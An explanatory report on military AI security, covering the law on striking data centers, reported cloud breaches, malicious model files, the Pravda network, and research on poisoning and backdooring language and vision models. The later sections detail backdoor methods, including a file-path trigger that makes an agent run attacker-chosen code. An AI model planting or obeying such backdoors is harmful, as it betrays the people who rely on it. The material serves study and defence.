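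The test comes from Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty supplementing the Geneva Conventions. Russia and Ukraine are parties to it. Iran, Israel and the United States are not, but lawyers generally agree that the same test binds every state as customary law. An attack may be aimed only at a military objective, which has to meet two conditions:

- The object makes an "effective contribution" to military action through its nature, location, purpose or use.
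- Destroying, capturing or disabling it offers a "definite military advantage" in the circumstances at the time.

Whether an ordinary data center is a lawful target usually depends on its use (what the military does with it now) or its purpose (what the military intends to do with it). The attacker has to judge each site separately. Just Security's *When Civilian Infrastructure Becomes a Lawful Target* (2026) explains that a state cannot declare an entire sector or network a target, and that a site becomes civilian again when its military use ends and there is no good reason to expect more.

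**A site now running a targeting model** contributes to military action, and shutting it down would normally hinder operations, so it meets both conditions. Lawyers disagree about what happens if the same model also runs elsewhere. In Just Security's analysis of the Gulf strikes, attacking the first site would still bring a definite advantage, but a smaller one that justifies less harm to civilians. Ronald Alcala and Hitoshi Nasu, who teach law at West Point, suggest in the Lieber Institute's *Dual-Purpose Objects* (2026) that spare capacity elsewhere may remove the advantage altogether. UNIDIR, by contrast, says backups should not affect the assessment. If Alcala and Nasu are right, copying the model to a second site may make the first illegal to attack as well as less useful to destroy.

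Having trained a military model in the past is not enough to make a site a lawful target. The Intercept asked the legal scholar Ioannis Kalpouzos about the Indiana site where Anthropic partly built Claude, which US forces reportedly used against Iran. Kalpouzos said the site could become a target if it were currently being used to train the model for military operations, for example by fine-tuning how it classifies objects. Microsoft and Amazon retrained Maven's vision models overnight in 2022, so a civilian site might become a military objective within a day.

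Planned retraining could also make the site a target, but sources disagree on how much proof the attacker needs. Just Security requires evidence reliable enough for a reasonable commander to conclude that the military will in fact use the site, and rules out speculation or the mere possibility of conversion. Alcala and Nasu would accept less, arguing that a contract for military use can be a sufficient sign of what an enemy intends, and that servers with suitable capabilities might qualify as targets before any military has used them. Their approach would expose many more commercial sites to attack, because powerful processors can run both civilian and military models. However, they add that capability alone should never create a presumption that a site is a target.

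Just Security gives records on park rangers employed by the US Army Corps of Engineers as an example of personnel files unrelated to military operations. The rangers have no part in those operations, so a site storing their files does not contribute to military action by doing so. Destroying the files might embarrass the government, but political or psychological effects do not count as a military advantage.

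Soldiers' pay records are a harder case. On March 11, 2026, a missile apparently fired by US or Israeli forces hit a Tehran data center of the state-run Bank Sepah, according to Georgia Tech. Harding writes that the site held salary data for the IRGC and the Iranian army and that the strike disrupted their pay. The bank's online services also went down. The United States claims a right to attack objects that support an enemy's "war-sustaining" capability, which it takes to include some sources of revenue. Most states and legal commentators reject this, because almost any part of an economy could then become a target. Pay records are more closely tied to an army than oil exports are, but missing a payday does not directly stop anyone from fighting. The legal case for the strike looks doubtful under the majority view without other evidence of military use.

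### Shared buildings and uncertain targets

A commercial data center may hold a targeting model and a hospital's records in the same room. Under the prevailing view, any effective military use makes the whole building a military objective. Schmitt supports the minority view that the rest of the building remains civilian if the attacker can identify and strike only the military part. A bomb can seldom destroy only the military servers in a shared room, because a fire can destroy servers that the blast misses.

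An attack on a military objective can still be unlawful. The rule of proportionality forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm is excessive compared with the expected military advantage, and the attacker must also take feasible precautions to reduce that harm. The United States and Israel do not count damage to the civilian parts of an indivisible military objective in this comparison. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) does, including damage to any servers that the attacker can identify as purely civilian. In the ICRC's view, the attacker would also have to consider a more precise method, such as a cyber operation that cuts off only the military customer.

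Both views count injuries to people in the building, damage to its neighbors and foreseeable physical harm elsewhere, such as deaths after a hospital loses its software, but neither counts inconvenience, such as losing access to a banking app for a day. An attacker may find it hard to foresee even serious effects, because outsiders rarely know which services depend on a site. León Castellanos-Jankiewicz of the Asser Institute told The Intercept that cloud systems are often opaque even to the companies that run them.

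Moffet and Travers take a stricter position in *AWS in the Cross-Hairs*, describing attacks on data centers as generally prohibited. They argue that striking a shared center risks being indiscriminate because a bomb cannot single out particular servers. They cite the Tallinn Manual, an expert study of how international law applies to cyber operations, which describes a cyber attack on a whole data center as indiscriminate when a narrower operation would disable the military servers. This supports their position when the attacker has a narrower option, but less so when a bomb is the only way to stop a model that is directing strikes. In that case, whether the attack is lawful depends on how much harm civilians would suffer.

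Often the attacker will not know whether a military is using the site. The prevailing rule is to presume that the site is civilian when in doubt. The Pentagon's Law of War Manual directs commanders to do so unless the available information shows otherwise. The attacker does not have to be certain. According to Just Security, how much doubt is acceptable depends on circumstances such as the value of the target and how many civilians would suffer if the attacker were wrong.

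Iranian state television said Iran struck Amazon's data centers "to identify" their military role. If that was the purpose, the attack was unlawful, because an attacker has to establish that role beforehand. The Intercept describes the same statement as an attempt to highlight the role, which would mean Iran believed it already knew what the role was. Moffet and Travers call the strikes likely war crimes because they see no sign of military use. Just Security says the strikes were illegal if no military was using the centers or was almost certain to use them, but it withholds final judgment until the facts are known. Just Security's position fits the public record better, since neither Amazon nor any military has disclosed who was using the sites.

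### Whether data is an "object"

The targeting rules protect civilian "objects," and lawyers developed them with physical things in mind, so it is unclear whether they apply when an intruder deletes or alters a civilian dataset without damaging any equipment. *Scenario 12*, part of a legal guide from the NATO-affiliated cyber defense center CCDCOE, examines this problem for military, civilian and propaganda data.

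Many lawyers hold that data is not an object, and that the law of targeting therefore gives civilian data little protection unless tampering would cause physical effects. Some categories, such as medical services, have special protection whether or not data counts as an object. Opponents consider this view dangerous when societies rely on digital records. If data is an object, deleting a city's land register could be an illegal attack on a civilian object, and an attacker who bombs a shared data center would have to count lost civilian data as well as wrecked machines. But treating data as an object could also put civilians at risk. UNIDIR points out that military data might then become a lawful target in itself, which an enemy could attack by destroying part of the building that houses it.

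CCDCOE's *Military objectives* notes that experts also disagree about whether an operation that only manipulates data is an "attack." This leaves the legal status of data poisoning uncertain. Suppose that in wartime a state corrupts a public image collection used by both drone developers and makers of farm machinery. If data is not an object and the changes cause no foreseeable physical harm, the ban on attacking civilian objects may not apply. If the state can foresee that machines trained on the images will injure people, the case for calling the operation an attack is much stronger. Conti's proposal to respect these limits voluntarily would therefore protect civilians in some cases where the binding rules might not.

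### The defender's duty to separate

The side that uses a data center for military purposes also has to take feasible precautions to protect civilians under its control from attack. Just Security describes several ways to do this. An armed force can run its own data centers, as South Korea does. When North Korea attacked South Korea's defense data center, civilian services were unaffected. A force that needs a commercial provider can use separate buildings or the portable data centers that Amazon makes for the Pentagon. If it has to share a building, it can at least avoid those that house health or banking systems.

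Sources disagree about how far a state must go to separate military computing from civilian computing. Moffet and Travers compare a shared data center to a munitions factory in a residential area and argue that states must physically separate the two. Just Security puts more weight on feasibility, which takes into account the success of military operations. Israel, for example, argues that state-owned centers alone cannot give it the processors and storage it gets from large technology companies. *Data Centers at War* (Klonowska and Schmitt, 2026) emphasizes that governments' decisions before a war about where data centers can be built and how well to protect them may determine the danger to civilians later.

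Separating military servers from civilian ones makes the military site easier to identify and removes most of the civilian harm that might have made an attack on it illegal. The Intercept reports, for example, that Microsoft reserves two cloud regions for the Pentagon and serves them from data centers in Des Moines, Iowa, and Northern Virginia. An enemy at war with the United States would have little doubt that it could legally attack either site. A commander who cares only about keeping the servers running may therefore prefer to hide them among those of civilian customers, which the duty to separate is meant to prevent.

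## Break-ins and contaminated data seen outside the laboratory

Hiding military servers among civilian ones may protect them from missiles but does little against network intruders. Several such break-ins and vulnerabilities became public in 2025 and 2026.

### The breach of Cloud One

The US Air Force started Cloud One in 2017 as a single platform for its computing needs. It combines services from Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle and runs scores of applications, many of them for pay, personnel records and maintenance. Others are closer to combat. Cloud-Based Command and Control brings together air defense radar and other data from across North America, and the Theater Integrated Combat Munitions System tracks bombs and missiles at more than 200 Air Force locations worldwide.

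On November 27, 2026, Stone and Satter reported for Reuters that hackers had breached the platform, citing three people familiar with the matter. Two of them said the Air Force had discovered the intrusion within the previous month or so, during work to upgrade the system. One source said the intruders had used a software vulnerability to reach the control plane, the cloud's administrative layer. Reuters could not determine who the hackers were, how far they got or whether they stole anything.

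After the discovery, the Air Force paused the transfer of back-office applications to Cloud One and blocked updates to applications already there. Staff therefore could not install fixes just as software companies were disclosing a new batch of serious vulnerabilities. Some users lost their administrator rights, and investigators called in US Cyber Command to assess the damage.

A day later, the Associated Press gave a much milder account in *Hackers got into the Air Force cloud computing system* (2026), carried by ABC News. An anonymous person familiar with the incident called it a minor nuisance that had not affected any classified or mission-critical system, and said the Pentagon's Cyber Defense Command had dealt with the threat. The White House's National Security Council and Homeland Security Council were nevertheless investigating.

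The two accounts are compatible if the Air Force's own precautions caused most of the disruption. But the most important claims, that the intruders reached the control plane and that nothing critical was affected, each come from one unnamed person. The term "mission-critical" is also unclear, since Cloud One hosts a system for air defense. The second claim may mean that the intruders never touched that system, or that investigators had found no sign that they did.

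The AP's source dated the break-in to early 2026. If that is right, nobody noticed it for about six months or more. Leidos, which now runs the platform, says it took over in May, according to DefenseScoop's *Cyber experts call for accountability following Cloud One breach* (2026). On those dates, the hackers got in while the previous contractor, SAIC, was in charge. Reuters puts the handover in 2025, which would make Leidos responsible for the whole period. SAIC declined to comment, and Leidos referred questions to the Air Force, which said only that it does not discuss the security or status of specific systems.

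Critics have focused on the delay. Nicolas Chaillan, the Air Force's chief software officer until 2021, told DefenseScoop that the service should be able to detect such an intrusion in minutes. He says the Air Force failed to keep up with the requirements he had set for Cloud One, including continuous monitoring. He knows the platform's design well, but he left five years ago and is defending his own record. In 2023, Cloud One's leaders claimed a "100% success rate" in repelling attacks, but that figure could include only the attacks they had detected.

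Taylar Rajic of CSIS doubts that the harm was minor, because personnel and logistics data are useful to an adversary even when unclassified. She also asks how well the Pentagon protects its classified systems if hackers could get into this system so easily. Her question is reasonable, but the breach doesn't show how secure the classified systems are, because they run on separate networks with different controls. Rajic and Chaillan both think the hackers probably did not need AI.

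### What control-plane access could allow

None of the press accounts mentions AI models or training data on Cloud One, and there is no public evidence that the intruders altered any records. We can only infer what they could have done from how clouds generally work.

Besides copying disks, an intruder with full permissions on a control plane could give a new account permission to edit a data store, so that later changes would look like an authorized user's. They could also replace a stored weights file, and the next server to start would load the altered version. Turning off logs or deleting backups would make any of this harder to discover and repair.

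An intruder might have far less power than that. Someone who reaches the control plane does not necessarily get every permission on it, and encryption can keep copied files unreadable if the keys are held elsewhere. Cloud One sits on top of four companies' clouds, each with its own control plane, and it is not publicly known which of these layers the hackers reached.

Altered records can mislead software even if its weights are intact. For example, if a planning model consulted the munitions system, a false count of missiles at one base could lead it to recommend a mission that the base could not supply, and an analyst checking the model would find nothing wrong with it.

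The longer an intrusion lasts, the more a force has to recheck. A hypothetical force might retrain a model at the end of every month and learn in early November that intruders have been able to edit its data store since the beginning of March. Eight versions of the model may have been trained on altered data, and every backup from those months may contain it. The force can return to its February copy and lose eight months of new footage, or check each later addition against an outside record, if it kept one. Andrew Lohn of Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology told DefenseScoop that systems should be able to recover quickly from a breach, but that nobody can recover from an attack they don't know about.

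### Maintenance staff in China

People who maintain a cloud company's systems can have some of the same access as a hacker. In July 2025 ProPublica revealed that Microsoft had used engineers in China for nearly a decade to help maintain the Pentagon's cloud systems. The Pentagon required anyone handling its sensitive data to be a US citizen, national or permanent resident. Microsoft complied by hiring "digital escorts," Americans with security clearances who entered commands on the foreign engineers' behalf.

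When a cloud product needed support, an engineer in China filed a request to do the work. An escort in the United States picked up the request, and the two met on a video call. The engineer briefly described the task, such as updating a firewall or fixing a bug, and sent the commands. The escort pasted them into the government's cloud, often without being able to tell what they did.

One contractor advertised escort jobs starting at $18 an hour. The main requirement was a clearance, and technical skill was only preferred. The contractor's team of about 50 handled hundreds of exchanges a month with engineers in China. Matthew Erickson, a former Microsoft engineer who worked on the arrangement, said an escort would have "no idea" if a script labeled as a server repair did something malicious. The systems held the most sensitive unclassified data, including material that directly supports military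 operations.

Microsoft replied that its global staff had no direct access to customer data or systems, and that a further internal review screened requests. A former vice president who helped develop the program said audit logs could reveal problems and the remaining risk was minimal. Erickson also thought an engineer could disrupt only a limited range of systems. These safeguards would probably catch an engineer who tried to download a database. They seem less useful against a small, plausible change to software, because somebody reading the log would need the expertise the escorts lacked.

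It is not known whether any engineer abused the arrangement. Microsoft stopped using staff in China for Pentagon systems that July, and in August the Pentagon sent the company a letter describing a "breach of trust." ProPublica reported that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth also opened an investigation into whether the engineers had, in his words, "put anything in the code that we didn't know about." By December the Pentagon would not comment on the inquiry's status.

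New rules in September 2025 banned the use of staff based in China and required companies to record maintenance by their other foreign engineers, according to ProPublica. In December Congress wrote into law a ban on access by people in China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, including indirect access, which would include work through an escort (ProPublica credits its own reporting for the change). The DoD Office of Inspector General's *Audit of Access to DoD Cloud Computing Environments* (2026) announces an audit, prompted by the same law, of contractors' access from such countries. These measures limit future access, but determining what happened over the previous decade depends on how complete Microsoft's old logs are and whether anyone qualified reviews them.

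### The intrusion at Anthropic

An AI developer may guard its model weights well but leave its office software exposed. On October 26, 2026, the security startup Cathedral disclosed that its AI agents had entered the business systems of Anthropic, which makes Claude, the model that the Maven Smart System relied on. Chowdhary explains in *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours* (2026) that the agents got in through third-party products for sales, human resources and IT administration. They reached salary details, job offers, meeting transcripts and internal messages about Anthropic's advanced models.

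Anthropic confirmed that Cathedral had accessed a limited set of these systems, but said Cathedral never reached model weights, source code or customers' conversations. Anthropic's monitoring flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and the company cut off the access the same day. It accused Cathedral of overstating the implications for national security and of not disclosing all of its testing. Cathedral said it had minimized its access to data.

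Even the 12-hour figure is disputed. Tangermann, in *Elon Musk-Linked Startup Says Its AI Agents Hacked Anthropic in Just Hours* (2026), reports Anthropic's statement that Cathedral first spent days trying to break into Anthropic's own software and gave up. Both accounts can be true if Cathedral started counting when its agents turned to the other companies' products. Each company has an interest in its version, since Cathedral sells security services and Anthropic has to reassure its customers.

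If Anthropic's account is right, the barrier between its offices and its weights held. An intelligence service could still use information outside that barrier. Messages about unreleased models might show who works on them, and salary records might suggest who could be tempted by money. The intrusion could have helped someone prepare to steal or alter a model, although Cathedral had no such aim and Anthropic found no evidence that anyone else had used the same vulnerabilities.

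### Malicious files on public model sites

Developers who download a free model also have to trust the file it comes in. Some common formats can hold code along with the weights, and that code may run as soon as someone opens the file. In February 2024 the software security company JFrog reported finding about 100 models on Hugging Face, the largest public site for sharing models, that could run harmful code in this way. One tried to open a connection that would let an outsider control the computer. JFrog thought a researcher testing the site's defenses might have written it, but the code would have worked on anyone who loaded the model.

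A year later ReversingLabs, another security company, found two more such models, which Hugging Face's scanner had not flagged as unsafe. The files were damaged, so loading them produced an error, but the harmful instructions ran first. Hugging Face removed the models within a day of the report. ReversingLabs considered them closer to a demonstration than to a working attack on real victims.

The harmful part in these cases was ordinary code, so the danger was to the computer, and the model's behavior hardly mattered. A force can largely avoid this danger by accepting only file formats that store nothing but numbers, though such a format would not remove a backdoor in the weights. The findings show that people have put hostile files where military developers look for models, and Ukraine's drone companies are among those that start from public models. No public report connects either discovery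 to a military system.

### The Pravda network

Contamination can also come from public web pages, without any break-in. The Pravda network is a large group of websites that republish material from Russian state media and pro-Russian social media accounts in dozens of languages. VIGINUM, the French government's agency for detecting foreign disinformation, exposed the network in February 2024. A year later the American Sunlight Project, a US nonprofit, estimated that the sites publish at least 3.6 million articles a year.

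Few people seem to read these sites. The pages are badly laid out and hard to search, and many are poor machine translations. The American Sunlight Project suggested, as one of several possible explanations, that the intended audience might be the software that collects text for AI developers. It called this "LLM grooming" (an LLM, or large language model, is the kind of model behind a chatbot). The poor design and small readership could also result from building the sites cheaply to copy posts automatically.

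Researchers have since tested whether the material turns up in chatbots' answers, with very different results. In March 2025 NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, asked ten chatbots about 15 false claims that the network had spread. Later that year, Maxim Alyukov, Mykola Makhortykh and colleagues published *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, a smaller test with four chatbots and 13 questions.

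| | NewsGuard | Alyukov and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbots tested | 10 | 4 |
| Answers collected | 450 | 416 |
| Answers that repeated a false claim | 33% | 5% |
| Answers that cited the network's sites | 12% | 8% |

The wording of the questions probably explains much of the gap in the third row. NewsGuard put each claim to the chatbots in three ways: as a neutral question, as a question that assumed the claim was true, and as a request from somebody who wanted to spread it. The last two invite a false answer. NewsGuard also sells data about unreliable sites to AI companies, so it has a commercial interest in the problem. The two tests differ less on how often the chatbots cited the network. Alyukov and colleagues report that in most such cases the chatbot warned that the source was unreliable or the claim disputed.

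They also disagree with NewsGuard about why chatbots cite the network's pages. In their test, the pages appeared mainly in answers about obscure claims that reputable outlets had hardly covered. They call such a gap a data void and conclude that the chatbots cited Pravda pages because there was little else to cite. On this view, the remedy is better coverage, or chatbots that tell users when good sources are scarce. Calling the Russian campaign successful would then overstate what the network achieved.

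The two explanations can both be true, because a propagandist can deliberately fill a gap that already exists. Neither test can reveal what the network's operators intended, and both leave it unclear how much of the false material had entered the models' weights. Blocking a site immediately stops a chatbot from citing pages it finds there through web search, but it doesn't remove claims the model learned from the site during training.

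The finding about data voids may be the more worrying one for a military. If an analyst used a language model to summarize open reports about a village where fighting broke out that morning, there might be only a handful of pages about it, and an enemy could have written most of them. Commercial chatbots answering questions about well-known news stories are a poor guide to how often this would work, since an intelligence service would normally have its own reporting as well.

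### A fatal error that nobody planted

Wrong data have killed people without enemy involvement. On May 7, 1999, during NATO's air campaign against Yugoslavia, an American B-2 bomber struck the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, killing three Chinese journalists and injuring about 20 people. It was meant to hit the headquarters of a Yugoslav arms agency a few hundred meters away. No AI was involved, but the bombing is unusually well documented because CIA director George Tenet explained it to Congress that July.

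Tenet described three failures. First, a CIA officer had the target agency's correct street address but chose the wrong building after estimating its location from the numbering on nearby streets, a method far too imprecise for aiming bombs. Second, the military and intelligence databases meant to catch such mistakes still listed the embassy at its old location, although it had moved in 1996. Third, nobody who reviewed the target detected either error. One intelligence officer doubted that the building was the right one and told colleagues, but the mission went ahead.

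China rejected the explanation. The Observer in Britain and Politiken in Denmark later reported that NATO had hit the embassy on purpose, which the United States denied. In 2000 the CIA dismissed one officer and reprimanded several others. If Tenet's account is correct, as the disciplinary action suggests, a single outdated fact was enough to make the safeguard fail, because several databases repeated it and checking one against another made it look correct.

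A check for tampering would have found nothing, because the embassy's entry was merely out of date. A modern targeting system that draws on many data feeds could make the same mistake faster if the feeds copy from one another.

An enemy could also cause a strike like this bombing by tampering with such a database. Someone with permission to edit it could do so by moving one entry or quietly blocking a correction. Investigators might then blame carelessness, since they would find the same kind of stale record that misled the CIA. To discover the tampering, they would need a log of who had changed the entry and when.

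### Whether anyone has poisoned a fielded military model

As of early December 2026, no public case shows that data poisoning degraded a military model in use. The known break-ins reached administrative layers or office software, the malicious model files attacked computers, and the Pravda tests used commercial chatbots. Laboratory experiments show that poisoning can work, but not whether anyone has used it against an army.

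This absence is weak evidence that no poisoning has succeeded, because a successful attack would be unlikely to become public. The Cloud One breach became known because it disrupted the work of many people, five of whom talked to Reuters. A poisoned vision model that misses a few vehicles would cause no such disruption, and an army that traced the misses to poisoning would probably keep it secret.

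A short calculation shows how little silence proves. Imagine an analyst who thinks there is a 20% chance that somebody has successfully poisoned a fielded military model. If it had happened, the analyst believes, the public would have a 5% chance of learning about it. After hearing of no case, the analyst should revise the 20% to

(0.2 × 0.95) / (0.2 × 0.95 + 0.8) ≈ 0.19,

or 19%. If the public had an 80% chance of learning about a real case, the same silence would reduce the estimate to about 5%. Both starting figures are invented, and nobody has good data from which to estimate them. Secrecy does not make poisoning more likely either, so an analyst who began at 1% would have no reason to go higher because armed forces say nothing.

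## Experiments on poisoned training data

Researchers can train the same model with and without poisoned data to measure how much altered data an attacker needs and whether ordinary tests would reveal the damage.

### How altered examples change a model

In training, a model predicts the label of each example, and software adjusts the model's weights to reduce the error. The adjustment works the same way whether the label is right or wrong, and the model tends to learn whichever pattern reduces the error most easily.

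Random wrong labels do little harm in small numbers. If 5% of the tank images are labeled "bus," the other 95% still push the weights toward the right answer. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, note that modern networks work well despite large amounts of random error. Wrong labels do more harm when they are concentrated on one class. Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017), in *BadNets*, cite an experiment in which poisoning 10% of the data made a model misclassify a chosen class 99% of the time. They add that a test on held-out data would probably have exposed the attack.

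Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, measured how language models get worse overall as the poisoned share of their training text grows. They used perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. The relative increase in perplexity on clean text roughly followed

increase ≈ *C* × *ε*^*a*,

where *ε* is the poisoned share and *C* and *a* are numbers fitted to the results. If the training objective changed smoothly with the poisoned share, *a* would normally be 2, and twice the poison would do four times the damage. In the experiments *a* was not a whole number, and it changed with the model's size and the length of training. General damage of this kind depends on the poisoned share, so an attacker has to supply more poison as the dataset grows.

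A trigger lets the attacker avoid a visible loss of accuracy. *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* (2026) uses the standard design, which adds a small white square to one corner of 5%, 10% or 20% of the training images and gives them all the same new label. A model can learn the new label for all the altered images by linking it to the square, and still use the usual features to classify the rest.

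A backdoor is harder to plant with correctly labeled poison. If an attacker puts a mark on pictures of buses and leaves the label "bus," a person checking the pictures finds nothing wrong. But the model can already predict the label from the shape of the bus, so it gains little by learning the mark. In *Poisoning-based Backdoor Attacks for Arbitrary Target Label with Positive Triggers* (2024), three existing methods failed with correctly labeled poison even at a 10% poisoning rate. To get around this, some attackers distort the object to make its own features less useful to the model, but this can take a lot of computing and access to similar data. *Checkerboard* (2026) presents a fixed pattern that needs neither, so correctly labeled poison may be getting easier to make.

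Some poisoning attacks use no trigger. According to *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?* (2020), these attacks are usually meant to make a model misclassify one particular image, while a backdoor affects any image that contains the trigger. A backdoor is more useful for hiding vehicles because a vehicle looks different in every frame.

### BadNets and collections of web images

Gu and colleagues at New York University considered a customer who pays an outside company to train a model, or who downloads a finished model and retrains it. They planted backdoors in a model that reads handwritten digits and in one that recognizes US road signs. A yellow Post-it note on a stop sign triggered the second backdoor, while accuracy on signs without a trigger fell by less than 1%. When the researchers retrained the US model to recognize Swedish signs, the trigger still reduced its accuracy by 25% on average.

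Ukrainian drone developers who retrain free public models on battle data are in a similar position to the second customer. But the attacker in the experiment had complete control over the original training and could even set the weights by hand. Someone who can only slip a few images into another party's dataset has much less power.

Carlini and colleagues investigated whether an outsider could get images into a large dataset. Many image datasets are lists of web addresses with captions, and each developer downloads the images later. When a domain's registration lapses, anyone can buy it and put different images at those addresses. For $60, the researchers could have controlled 0.01% of either LAION-400M or COYO-700M, which is 40,000 images in a dataset of 400 million. For $1,000, they could have controlled at least 0.02% of each of the ten datasets they studied, and 0.79% of the most exposed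 one.

"Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets Is Practical" also describes a weakness in datasets copied from Wikipedia. Volunteers usually undo vandalism within minutes, but the copying follows a predictable schedule, so a false edit made just before a page is copied would remain in the dataset.

Someone who buys a lapsed web domain can change the images it hosts but not their captions. This limits the attack, because the earlier work that found poisoning 0.01% of the data to be enough assumed an attacker who controlled both. The researchers knew of no actual attack on a web-scale dataset. Six of the ten datasets have since adopted hash checks to detect swapped images.

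### A fixed number of documents

In October 2025, Souly, Rando and colleagues from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute reported in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* that the success of one simple backdoor depended on the number of poisoned documents rather than their percentage of the training data. Earlier researchers had usually described the attacker's task as poisoning a certain percentage. The team trained 72 language models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters (weights). Larger models received proportionally more text, normally about 20 tokens (words or parts of words) per parameter. The researchers mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each training set.

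Each poisoned document began with ordinary text, continued with a trigger phrase and ended in several hundred random tokens. After training, the researchers gave the models 300 ordinary passages with and without the trigger and compared the perplexity of the output. When the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50, the output was noticeably gibberish. With 250 poisoned documents, the increase was over 200 in models of every size, but with 100 the attack failed.

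The 250 documents came to about 420,000 tokens. That was 0.0035% of the training text for a 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016% for the largest, which trained on more than 20 times as much clean text without becoming any harder to poison. A fixed count makes a great difference to an attacker who faces a large dataset:

| Documents in the training set | Poison needed at 0.1% | Poison needed at a fixed count |
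|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 1,000 | 250 |
| 100 million | 100,000 | 250 |

Smaller tests gave similar results for other behaviors. In one, the trigger made a model switch from English to German. In another, researchers fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter model to answer harmful requests only when they contained the trigger. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 hardly affected the attack success rate. Larger models may be easier to poison during fine-tuning. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) found that a 7-billion-parameter model needed fewer poisoned examples than a 1.5-billion-parameter model from the same family.

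The study's main limit is that the trigger in its largest experiment produced only gibberish, which in a military assistant would be an obvious loss of service. The researchers also did not test whether the backdoor survives post-training, the further training that turns a raw language model into a usable assistant. In the language-switching test, continued training on clean text slowly weakened the effect. Anthropic says it is unclear whether the pattern holds for larger models or more harmful behavior. As of early December 2026, there appears to be no public replication above 13 billion parameters.

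Writing 250 documents is also much easier than getting them into a training set. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated what would happen to poisoned comments on ordinary web pages, using a simulation so as not to harm real sites. They found comment sections on 3.4% of pages. About 71.9% of the comments survived conversion to plain text, and 5.5% of those got through the filters that developers use to remove poor material. The chance that an attempt on a random page succeeds is therefore

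0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013,

or 0.13%. To get 250 documents into the data, an attacker would have to try about 190,000 pages. A program could do that, though somebody might notice a campaign of this size. The estimate applies to text that developers collect from the open web. An intruder with permission to add files to a military data store could skip all these steps.

### More harmful behavior takes more poison

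In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tried to plant a more dangerous behavior in AI agents, models that carry out tasks by themselves, in this case by running commands on a computer. The trigger was supposed to make the agent download and run a program the attacker chose. The researchers trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters from scratch, then put them through several stages of post-training on clean data.

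The results for the largest model after all this training were:

| Trigger | Poison | Prompts on which the attack worked at least once in 32 tries | Success per try |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary file path | 0.1% of the text | 92.7% | 50.9% |
| Rare string of symbols | 0.1% of the text | 10.5% | 1.8% |
| Rare string of symbols | 2,500 documents (0.0005%) | 1.4% | 0.07% |
| Ordinary file path | 250 documents | 0% | 0% |

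In this experiment, 0.1% of the text was roughly half a million documents, so 250 documents is a poor estimate of what a more complex attack requires. It is also unclear whether the number required stays fixed as models and their training data grow. With the rare string as the trigger, 50,000 documents produced a success rate (at least once in 32 tries) of 20.8% in the 1.7-billion-parameter model but 0.8% in the largest model, which had trained on two and a half times as much text. However, each figure comes from a single training run, and results varied a lot between runs.

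The trigger was a file path that contained a company's name and could easily occur in normal work at that company, so the attacker would not need to insert anything once the agent was in use. The backdoor also worked with paths that had never appeared in the poisoned documents. On tests without the trigger, the poisoned models did about as well as clean ones.

The style of the poisoned documents strongly affected how often the attack succeeded. The figures in the table come from documents written as ordinary technical prose, such as notes on a software change, which stated as a fact that the trigger calls for the command. When the researchers instead used imitation conversations in which an agent obeyed the trigger, success with the file path fell from 92.7% to 3.2%. Technical prose is also harder for defenders to filter out than fake conversations.

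With the same share of poisoned data and the file path as the trigger, the attack's success rate rose from 13.1% in the smallest model to 92.7% in the largest. Graf and colleagues found the opposite trend for a milder effect, a bias toward one company over a competitor, such as Boeing over Airbus. After training to follow instructions, a model with 65 million parameters kept about 40% of the bias, and one with 709 million kept less than 15%. The two studies planted different behaviors and used different post-training, so neither gives a reliable forecast for the much larger models that armed forces are likely to use.

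### When clean data strengthens poison

Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found in *Homeopathic Learning* that mixing poisoned data with a large amount of trusted data can strengthen the poison's effect instead of diluting it. A buyer who cannot verify a dataset might mix it in this way as a precaution.

Researchers instructed a language model to answer only in German and had it continue lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The 5,000 lists it produced contained no German words. A copy of the model fine-tuned on these lists still answered Michael in English. The researchers then added 100,000 lists that the same model had written for other users without the German instruction. After training on this mixture, the copy answered 72% of Michael's questions in German and continued to answer everyone else in English.

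In the poisoned lists, Michael's name always appears with the task of continuing numbers. A model trained on these lists alone cannot separate the two, and it tends to associate the hidden influence of the German instruction with the task. The clean lists contain the same task without that influence, so only the name can explain the difference.

The researchers describe this with a simple statistical model. The strength of the backdoor, from 0 to 1, is

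*L* = 1 / (1 + *c*/*n*ₚ + *c*/(*a* + *q* × *n*꜀)).

Here *n*ₚ is the number of poisoned examples, *n*꜀ the number of clean ones, and *q* how closely the clean examples match the poisoned ones, from 0 to 1. The constants *a* and *c* represent how strongly training resists linking the behavior to the task and to the trigger. With the researchers' illustrative values of 50 and 1,500, 5,000 poisoned examples on their own give

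1 / (1 + 0.3 + 30) ≈ 0.03.

Adding 100,000 closely matched clean examples gives

1 / (1 + 0.3 + 0.015) ≈ 0.76.

If the clean data have nothing in common with the poison, *q* is 0 and the strength stays at 0.03. The formula reproduces the general shape of the results, but the researchers call it a simplified hypothesis. It does not explain, for example, why a very large amount of poison sometimes works without clean data.

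A second experiment is closer to military computer vision. The researchers took a small network that reads handwritten digits and fine-tuned it on 500 images of the digits 0 to 4, each with a white patch in one corner and the false label 7. They then tested the patch on the digits 5, 6, 8 and 9, which they had never poisoned, and the network read 9.8% of them as a 7. This rose to 60.5% when they added 9,000 clean images of the digits 0 to 4 to the training data. Without the patch, the network read at most 0.3% as a 7. The patch already worked on the digits 0 to 4 before the researchers added the clean images, but adding them spread the backdoor to the unpoisoned digits.

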